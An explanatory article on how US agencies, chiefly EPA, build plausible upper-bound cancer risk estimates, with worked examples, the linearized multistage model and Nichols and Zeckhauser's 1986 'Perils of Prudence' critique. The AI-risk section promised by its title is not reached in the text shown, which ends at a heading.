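# Plausible upper-bound risk estimates in US regulation, the "perils of prudence" critique, and what it implies for worst-case estimates of AI risk

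## How regulators turn uncertain evidence into a risk number

A plausible upper-bound risk estimate is a deliberately high figure that a US agency uses when it cannot tell how dangerous a substance is. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which uses these estimates the most, applies the term to a number that the true risk is unlikely to exceed. The true risk may be far lower, possibly zero. An agency could instead report an average of the values the risk might take. A high figure protects people if the danger turns out to be large, but it also makes most dangers look bigger than they are. If an agency inflates some dangers more than others, it may deal with them in the wrong order. Two Harvard policy scholars, Nichols and Zeckhauser, made this criticism in a 1986 magazine article, *The Perils of Prudence*. People who estimate the risks of advanced AI from thin evidence now face the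 same choice between a high figure and an average.

### Potency times dose

For a chemical that may cause cancer, the basic calculation is one multiplication:

lifetime risk = potency × daily dose

Potency, which EPA calls the cancer slope factor, is the added lifetime probability of cancer per unit of daily dose, measured in milligrams of the chemical per kilogram of body weight. EPA's *Basic Information about the Integrated Risk Information System* (IRIS, the source of the agency's toxicity values from 1985 until 2026) defines the slope factor for swallowed chemicals as an upper bound close to a 95 percent confidence limit. An upper confidence limit is the largest value consistent with the data at the stated confidence level. The potency is therefore already a cautious estimate before regulators multiply it by a dose.

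Suppose a well contains 35 micrograms of a solvent per litre, and the solvent has a potency of 0.02 per milligram per kilogram per day. *Dose-Response Assessment*, a UC Davis toxicology tutorial, gives the customary assumptions that an adult weighs 70 kilograms and drinks 2 litres of water a day. This adult would swallow 70 micrograms of solvent daily, or 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Multiplying this dose by the potency gives a lifetime risk of 0.00002, or 20 in a million.

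According to the glossary to EPA's National Air Toxics Assessment (*NATA*), a cancer risk of 20 in a million means that if a million people all had the same exposure continuously for 70 years, up to 20 of them would get cancer who otherwise would not have. The 20 is an upper bound. It is also a lifetime risk, so anyone comparing it with an annual risk has to multiply the annual figure by 70.

Twenty in a million is the risk to one person. Multiplying it by the number of people who drink the water gives the expected number of cases. If 500 people use the well, that is a hundredth of a case over 70 years. If the same water supplies 10 million people, it is 200 cases, or about three a year, though each drinker's risk is the same. Regulators care about both quantities, and the two can lead to different decisions. According to the National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels*,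 regulators tolerated a risk of 1 in 1,000 to the people most exposed to benzene where the extra cancers in the whole population were too few to matter. The Clean Air Act uses both measures. In its text on govinfo, one section sets a goal of cutting cancers due to small, scattered sources of toxic air pollution by at least 75 percent, while other parts of the same section test the risk to the single most exposed individual.

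### The four steps of an assessment

Somebody has to find the potency and the dose. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, divided the work into four steps, and EPA has followed the scheme ever since:

- *Hazard identification*: can the chemical cause cancer in people, and under what circumstances?
- *Dose-response assessment*: how does the probability of cancer change with the dose? The potency comes from this step.
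- *Exposure assessment*: how much of the chemical do people take in?
- *Risk characterization*: what risk follows, and how much confidence does it deserve?

IRIS covered hazard and dose-response. EPA's programme and regional offices estimated exposure and multiplied it by the potency estimate from IRIS, which already included cautious assumptions.

Dose-response is the hardest step. The risks that concern regulators are mostly 1 in 10,000 or smaller, and no affordable animal experiment could detect one extra tumour in 10,000 rats. Scientists therefore study high doses, where tumours are common enough to count, and extrapolate downwards. EPA's *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) call the dose where the extrapolation starts, near the bottom of the observed range, the "point of departure". Below it, there are no tumour data to show which curve is right. An agency fills such a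 gap in the science with a default assumption, which it uses unless there is good evidence for a different one. If too little is known about how a chemical causes cancer, EPA's default is a straight line down to zero, which means that halving the dose halves the risk and that any dose above zero carries some risk.

Drawing that line is partly a scientific judgement and partly a decision about how careful to be. In principle the two jobs are separate. Risk assessment estimates how large a risk is, and risk management decides what to do about it. In a paper on the agency's practices, EPA staff (2004) wrote that assessors choose the data, models and defaults, while managers decide how much protection to provide after weighing cost, law, technology and politics. But choosing a default that errs on the high side is already a decision to protect. Nichols and Zeckhauser complained that many nominally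 technical choices were really unacknowledged choices about values. EPA's staff accepted that assessment and management "are not necessarily separate", and said the agency's policy was that an assessment should neither knowingly underestimate a risk nor grossly overestimate it. They also wanted assessors to spell out their defaults to managers. A manager who does not know that the number is already high may well add a second margin of safety.

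### Uncertainty and variability

Uncertainty means not knowing a quantity's true value, while variability means that the value really differs between people or places. More research can reduce uncertainty but can only describe variability more accurately. In the well example, the solvent's potency is uncertain, and the amount of water people drink varies from person to person.

A "95 percent" figure means different things for water intake and for potency. An assessor who assumes the 95th percentile of water intake is describing a real person, who drinks more water than 95 percent of the population. But a risk calculated from a 95 percent upper limit on potency may not apply to anyone. Although people differ in their sensitivity to chemicals, an error in the potency itself shifts everyone's estimated risk in the same direction.

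The staff paper gives a good example from Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. To estimate a resident's exposure to contaminated soil, assessors use the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the *average* concentration, which is different from the 95th percentile of the soil samples. The limit may be far above the measured average if assessors take three samples from an acre, but it is close to that average if they take 300, because they then know the average well, even though the contamination still varies just as much across the site.

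A confidence limit also accounts for only part of the uncertainty. EPA distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about whether the model is right, and says the second is often hard to quantify. The 95 percent limit on a potency estimate allows for the small number of animals in an experiment, but it assumes that the model has the right dose-response curve below the observed doses and the right extrapolation from rats to people.

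### Mode, median, mean and 95th percentile

The probability distribution for an uncertain risk is usually lopsided, with many small values and a long tail of large ones. Analysts often describe such a risk with a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution tends to arise when a quantity is the product of several uncertain factors, as a risk estimate is. The table shows four summaries of a lognormal risk with a median of 1, in any unit, and a standard deviation (σ) of 2 on the natural-log scale.

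| Summary | Formula when the median is 1 | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | e^(−σ²) | 0.02 | The value where the probability curve peaks |
| Median | 1 | 1 | The truth is as likely to be above as below |
| Mean | e^(σ²/2) | 7.4 | The average, weighted by probability |
| 95th percentile | e^(1.645σ) | 27 | The truth has a 5 percent chance of being higher |

All four numbers are based on the same knowledge, and an analyst could honestly present any of them as the estimate. The 95th percentile is 27 times the median but less than four times the mean. The mean is so far above the median because the top 5 percent of possible values account for about 64 percent of it. The true risk has only a 16 percent chance of exceeding the mean.

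An agency that regulates a hundred chemicals can estimate the total number of cancers to expect by summing the mean, or expected value, for each chemical. It cannot do this with medians or 95th percentiles. A central estimate such as the median can be a worse guide to the number of cases than the upper bound. In this example, the 95th percentile overstates the expected harm by a factor of 3.6, while the median understates it by a factor of 7.4 and the mode by a factor of about 400. Anyone who wants to replace upper bounds with "realistic" figures should therefore specify which ones.

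The mean can even lie above the 95th percentile. EPA's staff imagined 100 soil samples, 97 of them with 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three with 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million and the mean is 19.47, which the staff paper misprints as 1.947. The mean of a lognormal distribution also exceeds the 95th percentile when σ is above about 3.3, a value that represents extreme uncertainty.

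### Screening, ranking and setting a limit

Whether a high figure does any damage depends on what the agency wants it for.

Screening means using a deliberately high risk estimate to decide which hazards an agency can safely set aside without further study. When EPA's air office screens a factory, it may begin with an imaginary person who lives outdoors at the point of highest pollution, 24 hours a day, for 70 years. EPA staff report that this person is nicknamed the "porch potato". If even the porch potato's risk is trivial, the office can stop there, with little effort. Otherwise, analysts use better information, such as the actual locations of nearby houses. Overstating the risk does little harm as long as this refinement takes place. The 2005 guidelines allow worst-case assumptions in screening that they would not allow in a full assessment, and for major decisions they call for central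 estimates alongside the bounds as far as practicable. As of 2004, though, the air office had never relaxed the 70-year, round-the-clock assumption. Its staff thought the data on people's movements were too weak, and pointed out that a family that moves may end up next door to a similar plant.

Ranking is more demanding, because the order of the hazards depends on how much each estimate overstates. The lognormal risk in the table has a mean of 7.4 and a 95th percentile of 27. A better-understood risk with a median of 10 and a σ of 0.5 has a mean of 11.3 and a 95th percentile of 23. An agency that ranks by the 95th percentile will deal with the poorly understood risk first, while an agency that ranks by expected harm, the mean, will deal with it second. Each agency applies the same rule to both chemicals without error, and the rankings differ because the 95th percentile gives extra weight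 to uncertainty.

To set a limit, an agency picks a risk it will tolerate, divides it by the upper-bound potency to get a daily dose, and converts the dose into a concentration. For the solvent in the well, a tolerated risk of 1 in a million gives a limit of 1.75 micrograms per litre, and 1 in 10,000 gives 175. If the true potency is a tenth of the upper bound, people who drink water at the stricter limit run a risk of 1 in 10 million. Using the upper bound therefore adds a margin of safety of unknown size.

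### The usual range of tolerated risk

Many US cancer limits correspond to a lifetime risk between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. The clearest statement of this range is in the Superfund cleanup rule, *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy* (eCFR), which generally accepts concentrations with an upper-bound risk in that range and uses 1 in 1,000,000 as the starting point where other legal standards are missing or too weak.

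Under the Clean Air Act, EPA uses the two ends of the range for different purposes. In its 1989 benzene rule, EPA generally capped the risk to the most exposed person at about 1 in 10,000, then tried to bring as many people as possible down to 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account. Congress wrote this two-step method into the Act by reference in 1990. EPA applies it within eight years of setting technology standards for an industry, to check whether the remaining pollution leaves "an ample margin of safety". The Act also lets EPA drop a whole category of polluters from its list if none of them could cause a risk "greater than one in one million" to the most exposed individual. A Clean Water Act rule for the Great Lakes caps the upper-bound risk from a single carcinogen at 1 in 100,000, which is inside the range.

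Food law is less strict than its reputation suggests. The Food and Drug Administration has treated risks of 1 in a million or less as insignificant under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, but it accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000 for PCBs in fish because the contamination was widespread and people benefit from eating fish. The National Academies' review cites a 1988 count by Travis and Hattemer-Frey in which 30 percent of the carcinogens examined still carried an estimated risk above 1 in 10,000 after regulation.

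Workplaces are the main exception. In 1980 the Supreme Court suggested that a risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working life was significant, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has not regulated workplace carcinogens below that level, largely because industry could not feasibly do better. That is ten times EPA's 1 in 10,000 for a factory's neighbour, but the two figures may not measure risk in the same way. Readers of Nichols and Zeckhauser's article objected, in a letter now filed as the Cato Institute's *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, that OSHA relied on best estimates of risk rather than upper bounds. If EPA's figure is the 95th percentile of a distribution like the one in the table, the mean is about 1 in 36,000, and if OSHA's best estimate is close to a mean, the worker's risk is 36 times the neighbour's.

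## How the upper bound became EPA's standard, 1970s to 1986

### From zero tolerance to a number

The Delaney clause, which Congress passed in 1958, forbids any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the amount. In 1962 Congress made an exception for livestock. Farmers could give animals a carcinogenic drug as long as tests approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no residue in the meat or milk. Because a crude test would miss residue that a very sensitive one might always find, FDA had to decide how sensitive the tests should be.

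FDA decided to start from a tolerable risk and work back to a dose. In 1973, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Identifying and Regulating Carcinogens* (1987), it proposed requiring tests that could detect the residue at which a person's upper-bound cancer risk would be 1 in 100 million. Toxicologists call such a dose a "virtually safe dose". *Estimating Upper Confidence Limits for Extra Risk in Quantal Multistage Models* (Bailer and Smith, 1994) describes it as a lower bound on the dose that produces a chosen risk. To find the dose, FDA adapted a method published in 1961 by Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute. Mantel and Bryan took an upper confidence limit on the tumour rate in the test animals and extrapolated down from it along a deliberately shallow curve, so that the estimated risk fell slowly as the dose fell.

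In 1977 FDA raised the tolerated risk to 1 in 1 million. It withdrew the rule in 1978 after a court challenge and proposed a new version in 1979 that used a straight line instead of Mantel and Bryan's curve. FDA still had no final rule in November 1987.

EPA came to the same kind of calculation through pesticides. In the early 1970s it moved to ban most uses of DDT and several other insecticides, and its lawyers summarised the expert testimony in lists of "cancer principles". In the DDT case they wrote that no exposure to a carcinogen was too small to matter and that the principle of zero tolerance should be expanded. Many scientists, companies and members of Congress objected. According to Anderson's *Quantitative Approaches in Use in the United States to Assess Cancer Risk*, they feared that EPA would treat every chemical that caused tumours in animals as equally dangerous and try to push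 exposure towards zero. EPA's Administrator had in fact weighed risks against benefits for each pesticide. But the agency was responsible for many chemicals, and the potency of carcinogens varies by a factor of 50 million or more, so it needed a way to set priorities.

In 1976 EPA set up a Carcinogen Assessment Group and published interim guidelines that filled less than four pages of the Federal Register. Assessors were to judge how likely a chemical was to cause cancer in people and, if it did, how much harm it would do at current and expected exposures. Anderson explains that EPA expressed the amount of harm as a range, from an upper bound down to a lower bound near zero. This was more lenient than zero tolerance, because regulators could cite a small upper bound as a reason to leave a chemical alone.

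The second answer was based on the assumption that the chemical was a human carcinogen. To get an expected value, an assessor would have to multiply the risk by the probability that this was true. EPA did not do so, and a doubtful carcinogen could therefore receive the same risk estimate as a proven one.

EPA assumed a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer risk at low doses. Anderson gives several reasons. Many carcinogens also cause mutations, which in most cases seem to have no safe threshold, and studies of people exposed to radiation, cigarette smoke and aflatoxin (a mould toxin) suggested that risk rises in proportion to dose. Most scientists also thought the true curve was unlikely to lie above the line. Because it could easily lie below, EPA treated the line as a plausible upper bound rather than a best estimate.

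Other agencies were moving in the same direction. In July 1979 EPA, FDA, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and a branch of the Agriculture Department asked for comments on a joint report, *Scientific Bases for Identification of Potential Carcinogens and Estimation of Risks* (Federal Register, 1979). Anderson notes that the report recommended the linear model for assessors who use only one model.

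### The benzene decision

OSHA resisted this trend. In its 1980 cancer policy, the agency said it would use numerical risk estimates only to set priorities. Once it classified a substance as a workplace carcinogen, it would make the exposure limit as strict as feasible.

The Supreme Court ruled out that approach in 1980, when it struck down OSHA's limit on benzene. It held that OSHA could regulate an exposure only if the exposure posed a "significant risk" and the regulation would reduce that risk significantly. An agency can hardly show that a risk is significant without estimating its size. The Office of Technology Assessment found that by 1987 all the main agencies that regulated carcinogens made numerical estimates of risk.

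Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality, also wrote that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty. It could use conservative assumptions about carcinogens, and risk overprotecting workers rather than underprotecting them, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions.

### The linearized multistage model

Until November 1980 EPA used the "one-hit" model, in which a single event can turn a cell cancerous. After public comments on its water quality criteria, it switched to the linearized multistage model. Anderson reports that the two models usually gave similar potency estimates, but that the multistage model gave lower ones when tumour rates rose steeply with dose.

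The idea behind the new model came from Peter Armitage and Richard Doll, who proposed that a cell passes through several stages before it becomes cancerous. This would explain why the rates of many cancers rise with roughly the third to sixth power of age. Later statisticians added the chemical by assuming that it speeds up each stage in proportion to the dose. Multiplying the rates of the stages together gives a polynomial in the dose, d:

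P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q0 + q1d + q2d² + … + qkdᵏ))

P(d) is the lifetime probability of cancer at a constant daily dose d, and none of the q's can be negative. The first term, q0, accounts for cancers that occur without the chemical. Regulators want to know the extra risk, which is the probability that an animal gets a tumour at dose d if it would not have had one otherwise:

extra risk = [P(d) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)] = 1 − exp(−(q1d + q2d² + …))

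The *Lay Description of the Linearized Multistage Model* explains how assessors get from tumour counts to a potency. First, a computer finds the values of the q's that make the observed tumour counts most probable. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, or best fit. The program then raises q1 above its best-fit value, adjusting the other q's each time to fit the data as well as they can, until a statistical test at the 95 percent level would reject the result. The largest value of q1 that the test does not reject is called q1*, and EPA used it as the chemical's potency. The upper bound on the risk at low doses is then q1* × dose.

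This upper bound is a straight line at low doses even if the data follow a curve. At a dose of 0.001, d² is only 0.000001, so a linear term of any appreciable size outweighs all the others. The best-fit value of the linear coefficient, q1, may well be zero, but some positive value is always consistent with the data, and the upper bound uses the largest such value.

Bailer and Smith give an example from an experiment in which female mice inhaled 1,3-butadiene, an industrial gas. None of the mice in the control group or at the two lowest concentrations developed a certain heart tumour, and the best-fit q1 was zero. The 95 percent upper limit on the extra risk was about 1.4 in 1,000 at 2 parts per million and about 1.4 in 100,000 at 0.02 parts per million, so it fell in proportion to the concentration. The best-fit risk fell much faster. Their fitted values imply that the upper limit was about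 600 times the best-fit risk at the higher concentration and about 80,000 times at the lower one. For lung tumours in the same experiment, which rose roughly in a straight line with concentration, the upper limit was 1.5 times the best-fit risk at both concentrations.

### Why EPA did not use the best fit

The best-fit slope at low doses can change enormously if one or two more animals get tumours. Suppose researchers give a chemical to two groups of 50 animals, one at 10 and the other at 20 milligrams per kilogram per day, and 20 animals in the high-dose group get tumours. The table shows how the results depend on the number of animals with tumours in the low-dose group when we ignore background tumours and fit the model with a linear and a squared term.

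| Tumours in the low-dose group | Best-fit q1 | Upper limit q1* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 6 of 50 | 0.00003 | 0.023 |
| 7 of 50 | 0.005 | 0.026 |

A difference of two mice could easily be due to chance, but at a dose of 0.001 milligrams per kilogram it raises the best-fit risk from about 1 in a billion to about 5 in a million. The upper bound rises by only about half, from 17 to 26 in a million. An agency that used the best fit could therefore declare a chemical thousands of times more dangerous because of chance alone.

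The upper bound is more stable partly because it depends so much on the size of the experiment. In the simplest case, 50 animals receive a single dose level of 10 milligrams per kilogram per day, there are no background tumours, and none of the animals gets a tumour. The best estimate of the risk is then zero. If each animal had a probability p of getting a tumour, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8 percent, which is the upper bound on the risk at that dose. Dividing by the dose gives a slope of about 0.006 per mg/kg/day.

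| Animals with tumours | Best-estimate slope | Upper-limit slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 0 of 500 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| 10 of 50 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| 100 of 500 | 0.022 | 0.026 |

(The programs that fit the full model use an approximate test, which would give a little under half the slopes in the first two rows.)

The first two chemicals may both be harmless, but the one tested on fewer animals has an upper limit ten times as high. The upper limit therefore measures lack of data as well as danger. When a chemical clearly causes tumours, the number of animals matters much less. With 10 tumours in 50 animals, the upper limit is 1.7 times the best estimate, and with 100 tumours in 500 animals it is 1.2 times.

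EPA would not normally have published a potency for a chemical that caused no tumours. Under its 1986 guidelines, assessors estimated risks for known and probable human carcinogens and for most possible ones, but not for chemicals with inadequate evidence or with evidence that they did not cause cancer. EPA did apply the same reasoning to studies of people. If a chemical caused cancer in animals but a good study found no extra cancer in exposed people, assessors could use that study to put an upper limit on the human risk.

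### The 1983 report and a failed revision

In 1982, officials appointed by President Reagan tried to narrow the use of linear extrapolation. In a draft on water quality, EPA proposed to keep it for carcinogens that cause mutations and to look for a dose with no observable effect for the rest. The White House science office criticised both high-dose animal tests and linear models in a draft of its own. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the White House draft caused considerable controversy among scientists, and congressional committees held hearings. Most of EPA's leaders then left office, largely because of other scandals, and scientists from several agencies rewrote the White House document. In the final version, published in 1985, they preferred models that are linear at low doses when data were limited and the mechanism was uncertain.

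During this dispute, the National Research Council published a 1983 report that divided risk assessment into four steps and urged agencies to write down in advance which assumptions they would make where the science was unsettled. The Council hoped such guidelines would make assessments more consistent and predictable, but warned that written rules might oversimplify the science or freeze it in place.

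The committee did not say how cautious the assumptions should be. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter in a National Academies book, quotes the committee's view that an assessment should describe the health consequences "as accurately as possible". Where science gave no basis for choosing between assumptions, the committee made no general recommendation but noted that the most conservative choice might be appropriate. EPA could therefore follow the committee's advice on guidelines and keep its upper bounds.

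### What EPA said its number meant

EPA proposed new guidelines in November 1984, published the final version in September 1986, and did not replace them until 2005. The guidelines made the linearized multistage model the default "in the absence of adequate information to the contrary".

EPA called the model's result a "plausible upper limit to the risk" and warned that it "does not necessarily give a realistic prediction". It said the true risk "is unknown, and may be as low as zero", and told assessors to state the whole range, from the lower limit to the upper. EPA said it had no established method for finding a "most likely" or "best" estimate within the range, but promised to provide such an estimate if suitable data and methods became available.

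It also called for rounding each estimate to one significant figure and attaching a code for the strength of the evidence. A risk of 2 in 10,000 from a "probable human carcinogen" with good evidence only from animals would appear as 2 × 10⁻⁴ [B2]. The code indicated how likely the chemical was to be a human carcinogen but did not change the risk estimate.

### The other defaults

The model was one of several conservative defaults. The table lists the others, with the main reasons for them from the 1986 guidelines and the National Academies chapter.

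| Default | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use the most sensitive species, strain and sex of animal | People may be as sensitive as the most sensitive animals. They also differ in their genes and health, and encounter many other harmful substances. |
| Convert doses from animals to people by body surface area | Some effects of drugs vary between species in proportion to surface area. |
| Count benign tumours along with malignant ones | Benign tumours often become malignant, and chemicals that cause one kind frequently cause the other. |
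| Assume that a person spends 70 years at the most polluted spot | Data on people's movements are weak, and a family that moves may end up near a similar plant. |

Assessors could depart from all these defaults except the last if they had better evidence about a particular chemical. If scientists knew which species responded most like humans, for instance, assessors were to use data from that species. They were also to leave out benign tumours of a type that does not turn malignant.

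Small animals have more skin for their weight than people do, so under surface-area scaling a dose of one milligram per kilogram is about six times as dangerous to a 70-kilogram person as to a rat, and about 13 times as dangerous as to a mouse. Several people who commented on the draft wanted EPA to use body weight as well, which would have given lower estimates. EPA kept surface area, citing the data on drugs.

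The 70-year assumption has a different origin. The 1986 guidelines recommended averaging a person's dose over a lifetime but left exposure methods to case-by-case judgement. The reasons in the table are the ones EPA's air office still gave in 2004.

EPA also defended the straight line on biological grounds. Everyone already has some risk of cancer. If a chemical speeds up the process that causes those cancers, a small dose should add risk almost exactly in proportion to its size. This argument does not cover chemicals that cause cancer in some other way, such as by damaging tissue only at high doses. Many commenters on the draft thought some chemicals caused liver tumours in mice this way. EPA replied that it could not ignore such tumours, but allowed assessors to give them less weight in some circumstances.

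### What the 95 percent covers

The 95 percent confidence level used to calculate q1* accounts only for sampling error, the chance that the animals in the experiment got more or fewer tumours than similar animals usually would. It does not cover assessors' earlier choices, such as which experiment, tumour type and model to use.

A good fit to the data does not show that the model is right. EPA acknowledged that several models may fit the same tumour counts reasonably well and still give very different risks at low doses.

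Using the most sensitive animals also changes what the 95 percent means. Suppose a chemical is equally potent in male and female rats and mice, and an assessor calculates a 95 percent upper limit from each of the four groups and keeps the highest. That limit will be too low only if all four are, which has a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. But it may still be too low for people if they are more sensitive than the animals.

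The limit is only approximate even for sampling error. Bailer and Smith simulated 1,000 experiments for each of 16 dose-response patterns and checked how often the standard upper limit was above the true risk. It was often above the true risk in more than the intended 95 percent of experiments when the true pattern was a curve, but in fewer than 95 percent when the pattern was a straight line, as EPA assumed for low doses.

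EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, suggested that every potency estimate come with a sensitivity analysis, in which assessors change each assumption and recalculate the risk to show how much the result depends on it. EPA agreed that assessors should describe their main assumptions and, as far as possible, estimate the uncertainties. But it declined to require a particular kind of analysis, because the important assumptions would differ from one chemical to the next.

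## The "perils of prudence" argument of 1986

Soon after EPA published its 1986 guidelines, Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser criticised them in the November/December issue of the magazine *Regulation*. Nichols had helped write EPA's cost-benefit analysis of lead in gasoline the year before. Their article draws on a more technical paper, *The Dangers of Caution* (1986), which they wrote for a volume on applied microeconomics.

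Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted putting numbers on risks. Without numbers, they wrote, regulators tend to demand whatever controls an industry can afford, and so spend too much on trivial risks in thriving industries and ignore larger risks in weaker ones. But they objected to making the numbers deliberately high, and made three claims about such conservative estimates. The estimates greatly overstate risks. They overstate some risks more than others, so agencies deal with hazards in the wrong order. And they make value judgments look like science.

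### Overstatement

Nichols and Zeckhauser examined an EPA assessment and found assumptions at every stage that raised the estimate. The table lists the main assumptions for which they gave a figure.

| Step | Assumption | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Factories will use a new dye for 40 years | The average economic life of such dyes was less than a third of that |
| Spread through the air | Pittsburgh's weather applies to benzene from chemical plants elsewhere | More than 50 percent too high on average, according to the industry |
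| Risk at low doses | Risk falls in a straight line with dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times the risk under other models |
| Statistical limit | The 95 percent upper limit replaces the best fit | Usually 2 or 3 times higher, sometimes by several powers of ten |
| Animals to people | Doses scale with surface area instead of weight | About 13 times higher from mouse data and 6 times from rat data |

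Other assumptions were not quantified. Assessors often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, and that nobody with a contaminated well would notice and buy bottled water. Nichols and Zeckhauser compared counting benign tumours, most of which never become malignant, to performing an autopsy on everyone who dies and blaming cancer for the death whenever the body contains any tumour.

Each assumption may look reasonable on its own, but the overstatements multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each factor at twice its expected value, their estimate will be 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser also cited a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which decision analysts considered two options for each of three choices: a linear or a nonlinear model, scaling by surface area or by weight, and data from mice or from rats.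 The highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and EPA's standard procedure would have produced an estimate at the top of the range.

The factor of 35,000 shows how uncertain the risk was, not how much EPA exaggerated it. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged that nobody could tell which set of assumptions gave the best estimate. They judged estimates against the expected value, and by that standard a single cautious choice exaggerates the risk much less than the table suggests. For example, the choice of scaling method changes the estimate from mice by a factor of 13, and studies of carcinogens in more than one species gave little reason to prefer either method. If each has an even chance of being right, the expected risk is 7 times the lower estimate, and scaling by surface area overstates it by a factor of only 1.9.

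More generally, an estimate with a probability *p* of being right cannot be more than 1/*p* times the expected value. Suppose a straight line gives 1,000 times the risk that a curve does. If the line has a 10 percent chance of being right, it overstates the expected risk by a factor of just under 10. It could overstate the expected risk by a factor of hundreds only if scientists were nearly certain it was wrong. A very large exaggeration is therefore more likely to come from several modest ones multiplied together, as in the 32-fold example.

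### Misordered priorities

If EPA multiplied every risk estimate by 10, the hazards would stay in the same order. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged that uniform exaggeration would give the public an inflated idea of the risks but would still let agencies compare them. Their claim about priorities therefore depends on some risks being exaggerated more than others.

"The Perils of Prudence" gives an example with two substances, A and B, where A is twice as dangerous as B. Assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If B's true risk is 1 unit and A's is 2, the assessors report 10 for B and 4 for A. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, although it is half as dangerous. An agency that controls B first, or bans it so that people switch to A, increases the harm.

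The order reverses because the overstatements differ by a factor of 5 while the true risks differ only by a factor of 2. If A were ten times as dangerous as B, it would still rank first, with a reported risk of 20 against 10. Uneven exaggeration therefore matters most when the true risks are fairly close. If no two overstatements differ by more than a factor of 5, the hazard the agency ranks first is at least a fifth as dangerous as the one that should be there. Carcinogens vary enormously in potency, so even crude estimates can separate the strongest from the weakest.

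Even under uniform guidelines, assessors would exaggerate the risks of some chemicals more than others. Nichols and Zeckhauser pointed out that if assessors always use the most sensitive species, the bias grows with the number of species tested, so a thoroughly studied chemical can look worse for that reason alone. The exaggeration also varies with the mix of benign and malignant tumours a chemical causes. And if assessors treat animal data more cautiously than human data, chemicals with no human studies will look more dangerous than the rest.

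New products are also at a disadvantage. Nobody knows how widely people will use them, so agencies have more room to assume wide use, and they may never assess the older products that the new ones would replace.

The bias is also likely to be largest when an agency is deciding what to work on, because that is when it has the least data. In the late 1970s EPA gave high priority to benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical. It relied on emission estimates about five times as high as its final ones. EPA later refined the estimates, as a good screening procedure requires, but it had already chosen its priority.

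Nichols and Zeckhauser thought the distortion was worst in comparisons between cancer and other dangers. Deaths in car crashes are easy to count, and in the debate over air bags, estimates of lives saved seemed far apart if they differed by a factor of 2. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Conservative estimates can therefore exaggerate poorly understood risks much more than well-measured ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser concluded that the federal government was spending too much of its additional money on carcinogens. They cited a review in the same issue by the government economist John Morrall, in which rules against cancer tended to cost far more per life saved than safety rules.

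### Lead and benzene

Their main real-world example was EPA's decision, announced in March 1985, to cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.10 (EPA 1985). *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues 1985), which had Nichols as one of its five authors, estimated the effects for the agency. It estimated that the rule would keep 172,000 children below the blood-lead level at which the Centers for Disease Control recommended follow-up in 1986 alone. It also estimated that the rule might prevent 5,160 deaths among middle-aged men by lowering their blood pressure.

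Refiners added lead to gasoline to raise its octane rating. Critics of the rule warned that refiners would make up for the lost octane by producing more benzene, which causes leukaemia. Nichols and Zeckhauser considered this a legitimate concern but said that the risk estimates for lead and benzene were not comparable, because analysts had used such different methods.

| | Lead | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
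| Evidence | People at or near current exposures | Workers exposed to several hundred parts per million |
| Extrapolation | Counted no harm to children below the official danger level | A straight line down to several parts per billion |
| People counted | For deaths, white men aged 40 to 59 | The whole US population |

If analysts had treated lead like benzene, they would have applied the results for these men to women, other races and other ages, and their estimate of deaths would have been many times higher. EPA did not use the deaths to justify the rule, because the studies linking lead to blood pressure were too new. Schwartz and colleagues' estimates imply that the other benefits alone were worth more than three times the cost in every year from 1985 to 1992.

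The difference in methods could have led EPA to keep lead in gasoline for fear of benzene. Nichols and Zeckhauser gave two reasons why it did not. First, even the conservative estimate for benzene from service stations was less than four cancer cases a year. Second, and probably more important politically, further analysis showed that the lead rule would reduce benzene emissions overall.

The second result came mostly from drivers who used the wrong fuel. About 15.5 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline were running on leaded, often because it was cheaper, and lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust. With so little lead allowed, leaded gasoline would lose its price advantage. Refiners would also move benzene from leaded to unleaded gasoline, which most drivers burned in cars with working converters. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that if all misuse of leaded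 gasoline stopped, benzene emissions would fall by about 18,000 tons in 1986. Using EPA's upper-bound estimate of benzene's potency, they calculated that this would prevent about four cases of leukaemia. Benzene evaporation from service stations and other parts of the gasoline trade would rise by less than 400 tons.

Analysts exaggerated some risks more than others in this case, but that did not lead to a bad decision. The estimated harms were so far apart that the difference in methods could not reverse their order. Nichols and Zeckhauser called it a happy ending and warned that regulators could not expect to be so lucky every time.

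### When a wrong order costs lives

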